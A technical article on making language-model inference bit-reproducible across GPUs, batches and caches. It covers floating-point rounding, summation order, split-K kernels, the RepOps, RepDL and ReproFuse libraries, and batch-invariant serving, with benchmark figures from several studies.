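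Software sometimes replaces the requested arithmetic with faster arithmetic. Cooper and colleagues warn that a matrix product of float32 numbers may run in TF32 on modern NVIDIA GPUs. Neighbouring TF32 numbers just above 1 are about 0.001 apart, so an input of 1.0004 becomes 1. PyTorch's switch for turning off TF32 does not affect kernels written in Triton, a popular language for GPU programs. Triton uses TF32 by default for float32 inputs on NVIDIA GPUs from the Ampere generation onward, and the programmer must request full precision for each matrix product.

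Subnormals are the nonzero numbers closest to zero in a format. Apple's GPUs replace them with zero, as do some compiler settings on other chips. In float32 this affects only numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ in magnitude, which rarely influence a model's output. The loss matters more in smaller formats, which have far fewer values. E4M3 has seven positive subnormals, all below 1/64, and in FP4 the subnormal 0.5 is one of only seven positive values. According to Fitzgibbon and colleagues, all known implementations of 8-bit floating point keep subnormals.

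"Fast-math" compiler options make several substitutions at once. NVIDIA's version replaces subnormals with zero, uses approximate division and square root, and swaps functions such as sine for faster, less accurate ones. Even division then loses its IEEE 754 guarantee. Cankaya reports that TileLang, the language in which DeepSeek wrote kernels for its V4 models, follows IEEE 754 by default for element-wise operations and applies fast-math only on request. A canonical form has to prohibit these options, and a build script can enforce this by setting the compiler's flags explicitly.

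### Correct rounding of elementary functions

One way to fix the exponential is to require correct rounding for it as well. Every implementation then has to return the representable number nearest to the exact value of eˣ. The specification doesn't need to describe an algorithm, because all correct algorithms give the same bits.

Rounding eˣ correctly is hard because a program can only approximate it, and the exact value may lie extremely close to the midpoint between two representable numbers. For example, e^2.2 is 9.0250135 to eight digits. In three-digit arithmetic, the nearest choices are 9.02 and 9.03, and their midpoint is 9.025. The correct answer is 9.03, but a program with an error of 0.00002 could calculate 9.02499 and return 9.02. A few extra digits are enough for most inputs, but you can't tell in advance how many a particular input will need. Mathematicians call this the table-maker's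 dilemma.

Many correctly rounded libraries work in two stages. They first compute an approximation with a few extra digits and a proven limit on its error. If every value within that limit rounds to the same number, the library returns that number. Otherwise, it repeats the calculation with more digits. For example, if the first stage approximates e^2.2 as 9.0250 with a possible error of 0.0001, the true value could be on either side of the midpoint between 9.02 and 9.03, so the library would need the second stage.

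The second stage can be slow. *Le projet CORE-MATH* (2022) compares two older libraries on the double-precision exponential. The slowest case took 6,500 times as long as the average in MathLib and 6.6 times as long in CR-LIBM. CR-LIBM's developers knew which inputs lie closest to a midpoint, so they could limit the second stage to the digits those inputs need.

Finding the hardest inputs is straightforward for float32, because it has only about 4.3 billion bit patterns and a computer can test a function of one variable on all of them. Another library, RLIBM, also relies on this small number. For each input, its developers compute the range of values that round to the correct answer, then search for a polynomial that stays within all the ranges. Exhaustive testing is not feasible in double precision or for functions of two variables, such as powers, where there are about 4.3 billion squared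 cases.

Correct rounding in float32 now adds little computing time on ordinary processors, and standard libraries have begun to adopt it. CORE-MATH is a collection of correctly rounded functions for use in other libraries. *Correct Rounding of Elementary Functions in IEEE754 Formats* lists it as covering all but two of the functions in the C23 standard in both float32 and double precision. The GNU C library, which most Linux systems use, had 21 correctly rounded float32 functions by February 2025 (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2025, *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*). Version 2.43 added more from CORE-MATH in January 2026, according to a reader's comment that quotes the release announcement (ubhofmann, 2026, *Mathematical functions*).

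Switching to a correctly rounded function may change some results once, but later versions can't change them again unless they introduce an error. With ordinary functions, any new version may change results. For example, Cankaya cites differences between versions of the GNU library in exp2f, the float32 function for powers of two.

### Special function units and their replacements

GPUs usually don't compute exponentials this way. NVIDIA's chips have special function units, circuits that look up a value in a built-in table and refine it. They provide powers of two for softmax, reciprocals for division, and reciprocal square roots for normalisation. Cankaya ran these instructions on every possible input and found that they always return the same answer on a given chip design. However, the answers can differ from the correctly rounded result by up to 2 units in the last place, where one unit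 is the gap between neighbouring representable numbers. The tables also differ between chip generations. An emulator can copy them (Cankaya's copy for powers of two takes up 4 GB), but a canonical form that has to run at full speed on several generations can't use these instructions directly.

The alternative is to build each function from operations that IEEE 754 guarantees. A typical program for eˣ

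- finds the whole number n nearest to x / ln 2;
- calculates the remainder r = x − n · ln 2;
- evaluates a polynomial p(r) that approximates eʳ;
- multiplies p(r) by 2ⁿ.

For e^2.2, n is 3, r is about 0.1206 and p(r) is about 1.1281, so the result is about 8 · 1.1281 = 9.025. If the specification fixes the constants, the coefficients and the order of the steps, including each FMA, every compliant chip returns the same bits, even if the result isn't correctly rounded. But everyone has to copy the same algorithm, including its mistakes, and a better polynomial would create a new canonical form.

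RepOps contains its own exponential, sine and hyperbolic tangent functions. Gensyn describes them as correctly rounded and says that they give identical results on every GPU that supports NVIDIA's CUDA software. Its documentation gives no proof or error bounds for the correct rounding, but the functions don't need to be correctly rounded for machines to agree. In RepDL, Xie and colleagues instead use correctly rounded libraries or calculate with extra precision.

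The error function, erf, needs separate treatment. It appears in GELU, a function that many models apply to their activations:

GELU(x) = x/2 · (1 + erf(x/√2))

The error function, erf, is not among the 39 functions in IEEE 754. The largest errors that *CORE-MATH* listed in 2023 for NVIDIA's CUDA 11.8 and AMD's ROCm 5.4 were both in 1 − erf(x), at 4.51 and 4.08 units in the last place respectively. RepOps computes erf in extended-precision fixed-point arithmetic, which represents each number as a whole number of tiny units. Additions are exact unless they overflow. Multiplications produce extra digits, but a program can remove them with integer instructions that give the same result on every chip.

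Sines and cosines allow a simpler solution in language models. Many models use them to encode the position of each token, and Cankaya found that CUDA's versions differ slightly from those in the GNU library. The angles depend only on the position and the model's constants, so a publisher can calculate all the sines and cosines once and distribute them with the weights. No other machine then has to evaluate the functions.

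### Converting quantised weights back

Many deployed models store their weights as 4-bit or 8-bit integers. The kernel recovers a weight as s · (q − z), where q is the stored integer, s is a scale shared by a group of weights, and z is an offset. This conversion needs the same rules as any other arithmetic, because the order of operations can change the rounded result. Suppose s = 0.234, q − z = 7 and the activation is 3. In three-digit arithmetic, a kernel that converts the weight first gets 0.234 · 7 = 1.64, and then 1.64 · 3 = 4.92. A kernel that applies the scale last gets 7 · 3 = 21, and then 0.234 · 21 = 4.91. Cooper and colleagues describe kernels that convert 4-bit integers to FP16 inside the matrix product, so the rounded weights never appear in memory. An auditor who checks only the stored weights would miss this step.

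In MXFP4 it usually doesn't matter when the scale is applied, because the scale is a power of two and multiplying by it changes only the exponent. NVFP4's block scales are not always powers of two, but multiplying a scale with 4 significant bits by an element with 2 gives at most 6, which bfloat16 can hold exactly. NVFP4's float32 scale for the whole array can have 24 significant bits, so a canonical form has to specify when to apply it.

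Servers may also convert activations to a small format while the model runs, and must then choose the scale. Rouhani and colleagues leave the detailed algorithm out of their specification but recommend a basic method. The scale is the largest power of two that doesn't exceed the largest number in the block, divided by 4, the largest power of two in FP4. If the largest number is 15, the scale is 8/4 = 2. Dividing 15 by 2 gives 7.5, which exceeds FP4's maximum of 6, so it is stored as 6 and represents 12. With a scale of 4, 15 becomes 3.75, which rounds to 4 and represents 16.

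### Do the standards for small formats fix accumulation?

OCP's specification fixes the encodings and block sizes. It also requires support for the dot product of two blocks, which multiplies matching elements and adds the products, but leaves the internal precision and the order of operations to the manufacturer, so two compliant chips can return different totals for identical blocks. Khronos, which maintains the SPIR-V format for GPU programs, left dot products out of its extension for small number types. OCP's formats are nevertheless "becoming a standard", according to *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026).

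P3109's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (IEEE, 2026) goes much further. The draft defines every operation, including the exponential and the logarithm, as the exact mathematical result rounded once. The dot product of two blocks is likewise the exact sum of the products, rounded once, so only one answer is permitted regardless of the order of addition.

But a chip can conform to the draft without offering this dot product. The required operations for its 8-bit and 4-bit formats include addition, multiplication and FMA, but not the exponential or any sum over a block. Manufacturers may also supply approximate versions of operations under different names if they declare the maximum error, which the draft measures in steps between representable values. The declared limit can be too loose to be useful. In one of IEEE's examples, a dot product of two eight-element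 blocks has a limit of 3 steps when all but the first two elements of each block are zero and no element exceeds 2 in magnitude. For all other inputs the limit is about 4.3 billion steps, which covers nearly the whole range of float32.

A canonical form could use the required FMA instead and add one product at a time in a fixed order. Even this might not work on every conforming chip. The draft lets each manufacturer choose one or more of float32, FP16 and bfloat16 for the accumulator, so two chips may have no accumulator format in common.

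P3109 is also unfinished. IEEE authorised the project in February 2023 and still lists it as active. Version 4.0 of the draft, from June 2026, warns against using it for compliance, and the working group issued version 4.1 in September. The editors generate the definitions from a machine-checked specification, but *FLoPS* (2026) still found several errors in the draft while formalising it separately in the proof language Lean. The working group has since corrected them.

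For now, developers who need the same bits across chips mostly avoid arithmetic in small floating-point formats. RepDL supports only float32, because Xie and colleagues consider low-precision arithmetic too dependent on the hardware. Cooper and colleagues keep weights in bfloat16 to save memory traffic, convert them exactly to float32 inside the kernel, and do all multiplication and addition in float32. RepOps also accumulates in float32.

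## Fixing the order of summation on one chip

IEEE 754 specifies the result of each addition but not the order in which to add several numbers, so the canonical form has to prescribe that order. Most of the difficulty is in matrix products, where a GPU gets its speed by splitting up the work.

### Four numbers, three totals

The exact sum of the float32 numbers 2²⁴, 1, 1 and 1 is 16,777,219, since 2²⁴ is 16,777,216. From 2²⁴ to 2²⁵, neighbouring float32 numbers are 2 apart, so an odd result lies exactly halfway between two of them, and the tie rule rounds it to the one that is a multiple of 4.

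| Order | First addition | Second addition | Third addition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 16,777,216 + 1 = 16,777,217, rounds to 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 + 1, rounds to 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 + 1, rounds to 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
| Pairwise | 16,777,216 + 1, rounds to 16,777,216 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 16,777,216 + 2 = 16,777,218, exact | 16,777,218 |
| Right to left | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 3 + 16,777,216 = 16,777,219, rounds to 16,777,220 | 16,777,220 |

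Adding from left to right loses each 1 separately to rounding. The other two orders add some of the small numbers together first, and their sum is large enough to change the total.

A canonical form may prescribe any of the three totals, but *CertiSum* (2026) points out that implementations can disagree if they fix different orders. The order a library uses is often hard to guess. *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) reconstructs the order used by the sum function of NumPy, a popular numerical library, on an Apple M3 Max, and finds a hierarchy with four levels.

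### How a GPU splits a matrix product

Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of K products, one for each position along a row of the first matrix and a column of the second. A GPU cuts the output matrix into rectangles called tiles and assigns each tile to a thread block, a group of threads that run together on one of the chip's multiprocessors.

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, sort a kernel's settings by whether they can change the result's bits. The height and width of the tiles can't, because every entry has its own running total whichever tile it belongs to. Nor can the number of loads from memory that a kernel starts in advance, since this affects when numbers arrive but not the order in which the kernel adds them. The settings that matter all concern the sum over K:

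- how many products a matrix unit adds in one instruction, before it rounds;
- whether the leftover products come first or last when K is not a multiple of the kernel's step;
- where the kernel cuts the sum into segments, and in which number format it stores and combines their totals.

Split-K divides the sum into segments that different thread blocks compute in parallel. Splitting the four numbers above in the middle turns the left-to-right sum into the pairwise one and changes the total from 16,777,216 to 16,777,218.

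Kernels use split-K when the output is too small to occupy the chip. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (Balusamy and Mohan, 2026) gives an example from a GPU with 188 multiprocessors. One small matrix product had only enough output for 3 thread blocks. Splitting each sum into eight segments raised the number of blocks to 24, and the time fell from 14.16 to 4.08 microseconds.

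Users rarely make these choices, because the vendor's library picks the kernel. NVIDIA guarantees bit-identical results from cuBLAS, its closed-source matrix library, only when the toolkit version, chip architecture and number of multiprocessors are the same, according to documentation quoted by a user in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*. NVIDIA also warns in its documentation that results may depend on the number of threads and the matrix's layout in memory.

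Kernels written in languages such as Triton often come with an autotuner, which times many configurations on the local machine and keeps the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on an A100, an L40S and an H100. The search selected the same configuration on all three GPUs for only 3 of 9 matrix shapes. When they repeated it on the A100, the result changed for one shape because two configurations were almost equally fast.

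Many of these choices would not have changed the result. For the small batches typical of text generation, Cooper and colleagues could choose from 72 configurations (18 tilings, each with four ways of splitting K), but these produced only four distinct results. An autotuner could therefore still choose among many configurations if it were restricted to ones that agree. To identify these, Yang and colleagues built a checker that groups compiled kernels by their order of operations.

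### Additions in arrival order

A split-K kernel computes its segments and then has to combine them. The simplest way is to use atomic additions, but then the order of summation depends on which thread block finishes first.

Language models mostly avoid atomic additions at inference, but Balusamy and Mohan found them in the LoRA adapter code of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. An adapter is a pair of small matrices that adjusts a model for a particular task without changing its original weights. The first matrix reduces the thousands of numbers representing a token to a few, often 16 or 32. Because this output is so small, the kernel splits K.

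The researchers recorded 27,440 of these operations and ran each one five times on identical inputs. In 97.61% of comparisons with the first run, at least one output number differed. The average difference was only about 10⁻⁸, but it was enough to affect the text. With greedy decoding and one request at a time, 17.30% of repeated answers to school mathematics problems differed from the first answer. In 45 of 2,700 comparisons a correct answer became wrong, and in 39 a wrong answer became correct, so average accuracy hardly changed.

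Balusamy and Mohan traced one wrong answer to a single number, which was −0.38574213 in one run and −0.38574225 in another. The midpoint between two neighbouring bfloat16 numbers lay between these values, so conversion to bfloat16 rounded them to −0.3848 and −0.3867, a gap about 16,000 times as large. When the researchers changed only this number and kept the order of all later LoRA sums fixed, the 36th token changed from "There" to "Each", and the final answer changed from 7, which was correct, to 8. They tested ten pairs of diverging runs in this way, and in two of them a single operation was enough to change the token.

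The solution keeps the eight parallel segments. Each thread block stores its total in its own memory location and increments a shared counter. The counter identifies the last block to finish, which then adds the eight totals in numerical order. The counter also uses atomic additions, but these are on integers, so their order doesn't affect the result. In repeated runs with a constant batch size, the outputs no longer varied. Generation took 1.69% longer on average than with atomic additions, but it was 19.2% faster than without split-K.

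The result still differs from that of the unsplit kernel, which is also deterministic but adds in a different order. A canonical form must therefore specify both the segments and the order for combining them.

### The fixed inner loop in RepOps

RepOps uses a simple rule for matrix products. Arun and colleagues describe it as three nested loops:

```
for each row i, in any order:
    for each column j, in any order:
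        total = 0
        for k = 1, 2, ..., K, in this order:
            total = total + A[i,k] * B[k,j]
        C[i,j] = total
```

Only the innermost loop has to run in sequence. For a product of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, this leaves about 16.8 million independent sums, far more than any GPU can work on at once.

According to Gensyn, the kernels in the current version vary the size of their output tiles to suit each GPU's on-chip memory, but the tile size along the summed dimension is the same on every GPU. This fits the findings of Yang and colleagues, since the shape of an output tile does not affect the order of addition within each sum.

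The prescribed order need not be one long sequence. Gensyn added split-K to the attention kernel for text generation in version 0.8.0.

### Sequential and pairwise sums in RepDL

Xie and colleagues offer two orders of summation in RepDL. The default is sequential, like the inner loop above. The alternative, pairwise summation, adds neighbouring numbers, then neighbouring results, and so on. Pairwise summation has its own function name, as is usual in RepDL.

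Sequential and pairwise summation both need 4,095 additions to sum 4,096 numbers. In a sequential sum, each addition has to wait for the one before it. Pairwise summation needs only 12 rounds, and the additions within a round can run in parallel. It also tends to be more accurate for long sums. If a program adds 2²⁵ ones in float32, the sequential total stops growing at 2²⁴, half the correct value, while the pairwise total is exact.

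Sequential sums are still efficient if there are enough of them to keep every core busy. Xie and colleagues give the example of the image classifier ResNet-50, in which several layers compute 802,816 independent sums per image, while an A100 has 6,912 cores. Language models don't always provide this much work. When a model generates text for a single user, a layer with 4,096 outputs computes only 4,096 sums per token, so some of the A100's cores would be idle.

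Pairwise order can be fast on a GPU. Yang and colleagues added a balanced pairwise order to Triton's compiler and tested it on sums and similar operations. In 19 of 27 measurements on two GPU types, it ran within 10% of the speed the compiler reached when free to choose the order.

RepDL is easy to try, because a single call, repdl.from_torch_module(model), converts an existing PyTorch model. The library supports training as well as inference. Its repository includes a script that trains a small classifier of handwritten digits, and the hashes that users should get for the trained model and its logits. But RepDL covers only part of PyTorch, and Microsoft describes it as a research project not meant for production. It also supports only float32, so weights take up twice as much memory as in bfloat16. Xie and colleagues call the loss of speed mild but give no measurements.

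### What RepOps costs

Arun and colleagues published measurements for RepOps in 2025. The table shows how much longer programs took with RepOps than with PyTorch and NVIDIA's own libraries. An overhead of 100% means the program took twice as long.

| Model and task | T4 (16 GB) | A100 (40 GB) | A100 (80 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, inference | 74% | 84% | – |
| DistilBERT, training | 258% | 312% | – |
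| Llama-1B, inference | 218% | 58% | – |
| Llama-1B, training | 374% | 67% | – |
| Llama-8B, inference | – | – | 98% |
| Llama-8B, LoRA fine-tuning | – | – | 126% |

Small matrices had the highest overhead because they offer few independent sums. It was around 200% for matrices with 256 rows and columns. For large ones, it levelled off at about 35% on the T4 and 60–70% on an RTX 3090. DistilBERT, a language model with only 66 million parameters, did badly on the A100 partly for this reason and partly because it uses several operations that the developers had not optimised.

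Both sides of the comparison ran in float32, whereas most providers run language models in 16 bits or fewer. The table therefore shows the overhead of RepOps' kernels but not that of using float32.

The software has since become faster. In April 2026, Gensyn announced that version 0.2.0 had reduced the overhead of reproducible inference "by 3x". It did not specify the model, GPU or baseline in the announcement, so dividing the table's percentages by three would not give reliable current figures. Later versions are faster still, but Gensyn has not published percentages for them either.

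### ReproFuse: four rules for matrix products

ReproFuse, which Cooper and colleagues presented in September 2026, comes with more detailed measurements. It replaces the matrix products that involve learned weights, following four rules:

- All multiplications and additions use IEEE 754 fused multiply-adds on the GPU's ordinary cores.
- Kernels have settings chosen in advance, and no autotuner runs on the user's machine.
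- Split-K uses a number of segments that depends only on K. One program adds up each segment in sequence, and a second kernel combines the totals in ascending order.
- The shape of the matrices alone determines the configuration. For up to 64 rows, even the number of rows has no influence, which also makes these products batch-invariant.

The researchers tested the rules by dropping them one at a time. Without the first rule, the kernels used the matrix units in TF32, and none of nine matrix products matched on all three GPUs. The A100 and the L40S gave identical results for all nine because they use the same matrix instruction, but the H100 uses a different one. TF32 also increased the error about 160-fold.

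The second rule usually adds little computing time. On shapes that occur in the tested models, the preset configuration took 1.4% longer than the best one in the median case and 21.9% longer in the worst. On an artificial product of a 100 × 1,000 matrix and a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, it took 29 to 70 times as long as the best one. The preset tiles were so large that only eight covered the output, which left most of each GPU idle.

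Dropping the third rule had the most visible effect. With atomic additions, 50 runs on one GPU gave 50 different results in 15 of 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU. The ordered version always gave the same result and was 4.2% faster in the median case. The number of segments matters too. A common method chooses it based on the number of multiprocessors, which gave 2 segments on the A100, 8 on the L40S and 16 on the H100 for the same matrix product.

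### Does the text still differ between GPUs?

Cooper and colleagues first compared individual matrix products. They generated inputs for seven cases on a CPU, so that all three GPUs received the same bits. The cases included one-token-at-a-time generation (decode), the processing of whole prompts (prefill), weights in bfloat16 and float32, and awkward sizes. With ReproFuse, every element of every output matched across the three GPUs. With LayerCast, an earlier method that converts bfloat16 weights to float32 and then calls NVIDIA's library, none of the seven outputs matched on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, between 88% and 99% of the elements differed.

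The next test used complete models with greedy decoding. The table shows the percentage of problems for which the three GPUs did not all produce the same text. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH500 and AIME24 contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary bfloat16 | LayerCast | ReproFuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
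| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | GSM8K | 88.86 | 0.15 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 93.00 | 0.40 | 0 |
| | AIME24 | 100.00 | 0 | 0 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 100.00 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 66.64 | 0 | 0 |
| | MATH500 | 79.60 | 0 | 0 |
| | AIME24 | 86.67 | 0 | 0 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 30.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 70.81 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| | MATH500 | 83.60 | 0 | 0 |
| | AIME24 | 100.00 | 0 | 0 |
| | GPQA-Diamond | 99.49 | 0.51 | 0 |

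Without countermeasures, the GPUs disagreed on 31% to 100% of problems. ReproFuse eliminated the disagreements in eleven of the twelve rows. Its advantage over LayerCast in this table is small in absolute terms. Out of roughly 6,000 problems, the GPUs disagreed on about nine with LayerCast and one with ReproFuse. The comparison of individual matrix products is much stronger evidence for a fixed order, because it doesn't depend on whether a small difference changes a token.

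The one remaining case is the tied token described earlier, which Cooper and colleagues traced to the first layer of the model. The matrix product that feeds attention was identical on all three GPUs, but the output of attention on the H100 differed by about 6 × 10⁻⁸. ReproFuse leaves attention, normalisation and token selection to existing software, which can use different code on different chips.

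This gap matters more for audits than the table shows. Cooper and colleagues also compared the difference between the two highest logits at each token. This difference was bitwise identical on the A100 and the L40S at 98.4% of positions, but the H100 matched the others at only 9.6%. An auditor who compared hashes of the logits from an H100 with those from one of the others would therefore find mismatches at almost every position, even where the text was the same. ReproFuse provides a canonical form for matrix products with learned weights, but not yet for a whole model.

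### The price of idle matrix units

ReproFuse was faster than LayerCast in all 36 combinations of model, benchmark and GPU, by a factor of 1.17 to 1.43 on the A100 and H100 and 1.6 to 3.1 on the L40S, mainly because it moves half as many bytes per weight. LayerCast writes a float32 copy of each weight matrix to memory and reads it back, whereas ReproFuse reads the bfloat16 weights and converts them inside the kernel.

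A provider deciding whether to adopt the method would instead compare it with ordinary bfloat16 inference. Cooper and colleagues show those running times only in a chart, without stating a ratio, but they do report how much avoiding the matrix units slows individual matrix products. Compared with TF32, the typical product took 2.4 times as long in decode and 5.6 times as long in prefill. The matrix units are even faster in bfloat16. On the A100, they can carry out up to 312 trillion bfloat16 operations per second, 16 times as many as the ordinary cores can in float32.

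How much of this a user notices depends on how many tokens the GPU processes at once. For each two-byte weight it reads, the GPU does one multiplication and one addition per token, or one operation per byte per token. The A100's ordinary cores can do about 12.5 operations in the time it takes to read a byte from memory. Faster arithmetic would therefore help little when decoding a single request, because the cores mostly wait for memory, but with 32 requests at once the arithmetic is the bottleneck. In prefill, where the GPU may process thousands of prompt tokens together, the arithmetic takes the ordinary cores far longer than reading the weights.

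The restriction also changes which hardware is worth buying. In decode with 32 requests, ReproFuse ran four of the five kinds of matrix product in Llama-3.2-3B faster on the L40S than on the H100. One of them took 89 microseconds on the L40S and 132 on the H100. The H100 has more than twice the memory bandwidth and much faster matrix units, but its ordinary cores peak at 51.2 trillion operations per second, compared with 91.6 trillion on the L40S.

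### Keeping the matrix units and the order

A kernel can use matrix units and still have a fixed order of summation. Cankaya explains that software determines the order of everything outside a matrix instruction, while the hardware determines how the products inside it are added. Yang and colleagues worked out the part of the order that cuBLAS controls and reproduced it in Triton kernels that use the matrix units.

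To find where cuBLAS cuts a sum, researchers gave it inputs whose products were all zero except three: a tiny number r, a large number L and its negative, −L. If the kernel adds L to a total that already contains r, r is lost to rounding, and adding −L then leaves 0. If L and −L cancel in a different segment from r, the result is r. In one test with K = 576, the researchers kept r at position 0 and moved the neighbouring pair L, −L along the sum. The result was 0 until the pair reached position 192, where it became r. It returned to 0 at position 383, where L and −L fell on either side of the next cut. The kernel had therefore split the sum into three segments of 192.

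Yang and colleagues collected such rules for three GPU types and compared their kernels with cuBLAS on random matrix shapes, including 110,813 in 16-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's GB300. The only mismatches came from a bug in cuBLAS. With K = 8,648 products to sum, for example, one cuBLAS algorithm divides 8,640 evenly among nine thread blocks and omits the last eight, so it returns 8,640 when all inputs are 1. Anyone who adopted a vendor's library as the canonical form would have to decide whether to include such bugs.

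Fixing the order reduced speed only slightly here. For large matrix products, the kernels that matched cuBLAS's output bit for bit ran at 56% to 93% of its speed, depending on the type of layer. Triton kernels that could sum in any order reached 61% to 88%. When a kernel also included the operation that follows the product, the bit-exact version ran at 95% to 168% of the speed of cuBLAS plus a separate kernel, mainly because the GPU started one kernel instead of two.

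These kernels match cuBLAS on the same type of GPU. Yang and colleagues did not test whether one fixed order gives the same bits on different GPUs, but the TF32 experiment by Cooper and colleagues suggests that it often would not. In that experiment, the A100 and the H100 ran the same Triton kernels with the same settings but gave different results for all nine matrix products, because their matrix units add the terms differently.

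## Keeping the result independent of batch, cache and number of chips

A fixed order of summation is harder to keep on a busy server, where matrix shapes keep changing. In decode, the server takes one new token from every active request and processes them together as the rows of a matrix, so 20 active requests make a matrix with 20 rows. The number of rows affects which kernel the library picks and, as in the batch-size test described earlier, how that kernel splits its sums.

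Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with greedy decoding, and got 80 distinct responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

How a server divides up a single request has the same effect. Chunked prefill processes a long prompt in several pieces. Prefix caching skips the beginning of a prompt if the server has already processed that part. Speculative decoding uses a method that needs little compute to guess several tokens, which the model then checks in one pass. Each of these features changes how many tokens the model handles at once, and therefore the shapes of the matrices.

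### Batch-invariant kernels

In the kernels that Thinking Machines Lab released in September 2025, the order of additions for a token does not depend on how many other tokens the kernel processes. It may depend on the length of the sum, which is the same for every batch. Element-wise operations rarely cause trouble, so the lab rewrote the three operations that contain reductions.

For RMSNorm, one multiprocessor adds up all the squares for a token. A larger batch only gives each multiprocessor more tokens. A small batch leaves some multiprocessors idle. An ordinary kernel would then split one token's sum across several of them, which changes the order of addition. The lab accepts the idle time because small batches finish quickly.

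For matrix products, the lab compiles one kernel configuration, without split-K, and uses it for every shape. Small batches can also keep split-K if the segments are fixed, as in ReproFuse. The configuration also has to fix the matrix-unit instruction, since instructions for different tile sizes may add their terms in different orders. Using one configuration wastes work on small batches, because an instruction built for 256 rows does the same amount of arithmetic when only 32 rows contain data. For a single row, the fastest kernels usually don't use the matrix units at all.

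Attention is harder because its sums run over all earlier tokens of the request. The KV cache stores two lists of numbers for each of those tokens, a key and a value. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a request has 80 tokens in the cache and 48 new ones. A kernel that handles the two groups separately needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. If nothing is in the cache, the same 128 tokens fill four blocks, so the kernel groups the additions differently. The lab solves this by writing the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel starts, so that the kernel always reads all the tokens as one sequence.

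During decode, a long context also has to be split into segments, because a single new token per request gives the GPU too little parallel work. Attention kernels usually choose enough segments to fill the chip and divide the context evenly among them. With four segments, a context of 1,000 stored tokens is split after tokens 250, 500 and 750. In a larger batch, two segments may be enough, which leaves only the split after token 500.

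The lab fixes the size of the segments and lets their number grow. With a size of 256, 1,000 tokens form three full segments and a remainder of 232. The cuts fall after tokens 256, 512 and 768 regardless of the batch size and of how many tokens the server processes at once. Always using four equal segments would let the cuts move. If the server processed token 1,000 in a chunk that ends at token 1,200, the segments would be 300 tokens long instead of 250.

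With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

### What batch invariance costs

Thinking Machines Lab measured the slowdown for a single operation and for a whole server. Its matrix-product kernel runs about 20% slower than cuBLAS. In the server test, Qwen3-8B ran on one GPU and answered 1,000 requests with about 100 tokens each. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, which is 62% longer than standard vLLM. The lab attributes much of the slowdown to attention code that it had not optimised.

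In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran the lab's matrix-product kernel on an H100 with the shapes of one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for cuBLAS. At a 63% lower speed, the product takes 2.7 times as long, a much larger slowdown than a 62% increase in time.

Measurements of complete systems differ just as widely. The table includes results from *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) and *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026).

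| Source | System | Cost of batch invariance |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM, Qwen3-8B | 62% more time |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang, Llama-3.1-8B, H100 | 24–36% lower throughput |
| Zhang, Ding and colleagues | SGLang, Qwen3-8B, four H20 GPUs, 64 requests at once | 10–33% more time |
| Qi and colleagues | vLLM, Qwen3-8B and 14B, 4 requests at once | 118–150% more time |
| Rane | vLLM, Qwen3-4B, RTX 5070 Ti, up to 128 requests at once | about 4% slower |

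Maturing software can't fully explain the differences, because the highest and lowest figures both date from November 2026. Batch size probably matters more. Qi and colleagues processed four requests at a time, and the fixed configuration is most wasteful with small batches. Rane's figure is a rough measurement from a shared GPU, and a provider would have to measure the overhead on its own hardware and traffic.

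### What a warm cache changes

AI agents benefit greatly from prefix caching because they resend the whole growing conversation to the model at every step. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how prefix caching affects reproducibility, using 80 tool-use tasks of about ten requests each and greedy decoding. Requests were sent one at a time so that no other request could affect the batch. With prefix caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every log-probability for all ten combinations of model, weight format and serving software.

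Turning on prefix caching changed the course of 36.2% of tasks at 16 bits and 75.0% at 4 bits with Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. These figures come from one order of tasks. In ten random orders, with a second cache switched off, the averages were 37.4% and 82.5%. In vLLM, prefix caching changed the course of 62.5% of tasks for the same model at 16 bits.

This probably happened because the server computed the reused keys and values in a different shape. It computed those for the agent's own earlier output one token at a time during decode, whereas a server without the cache recomputes them together in prefill.

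The study suggests that compressed weights make matters worse by enlarging the numerical difference between the two paths, rather than by bringing the two best candidates closer together. About 0.6% of tokens had a decision margin below 0.1 logits at both 16 and 4 bits, but the typical change in that margin grew from 0.028 logits at 16 bits to 0.16 at 4 bits. Converting the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit file and using the 16-bit kernels reduced the share of tasks changed by caching from 81.9% to 33.4%. The weights had almost the same values in both cases, so most of the effect comes from llama.cpp's arithmetic for compressed weights, which rounds the activations to 8 bits. A tiny difference can then push a number over a rounding boundary.

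The second cache in llama.cpp stores whole conversations and is on by default. Repeating the same 4-bit workload changed the results of 31 of 80 tasks with this cache on, and of only one with it off. Restoring the cache to a known state before each run made the results repeat exactly, but results with and without reuse still differed. The output therefore depends on the contents of the cache as well as the request, so an auditor checking it has to know what the server processed earlier, unless the kernels produce the same keys and values with or without reuse.

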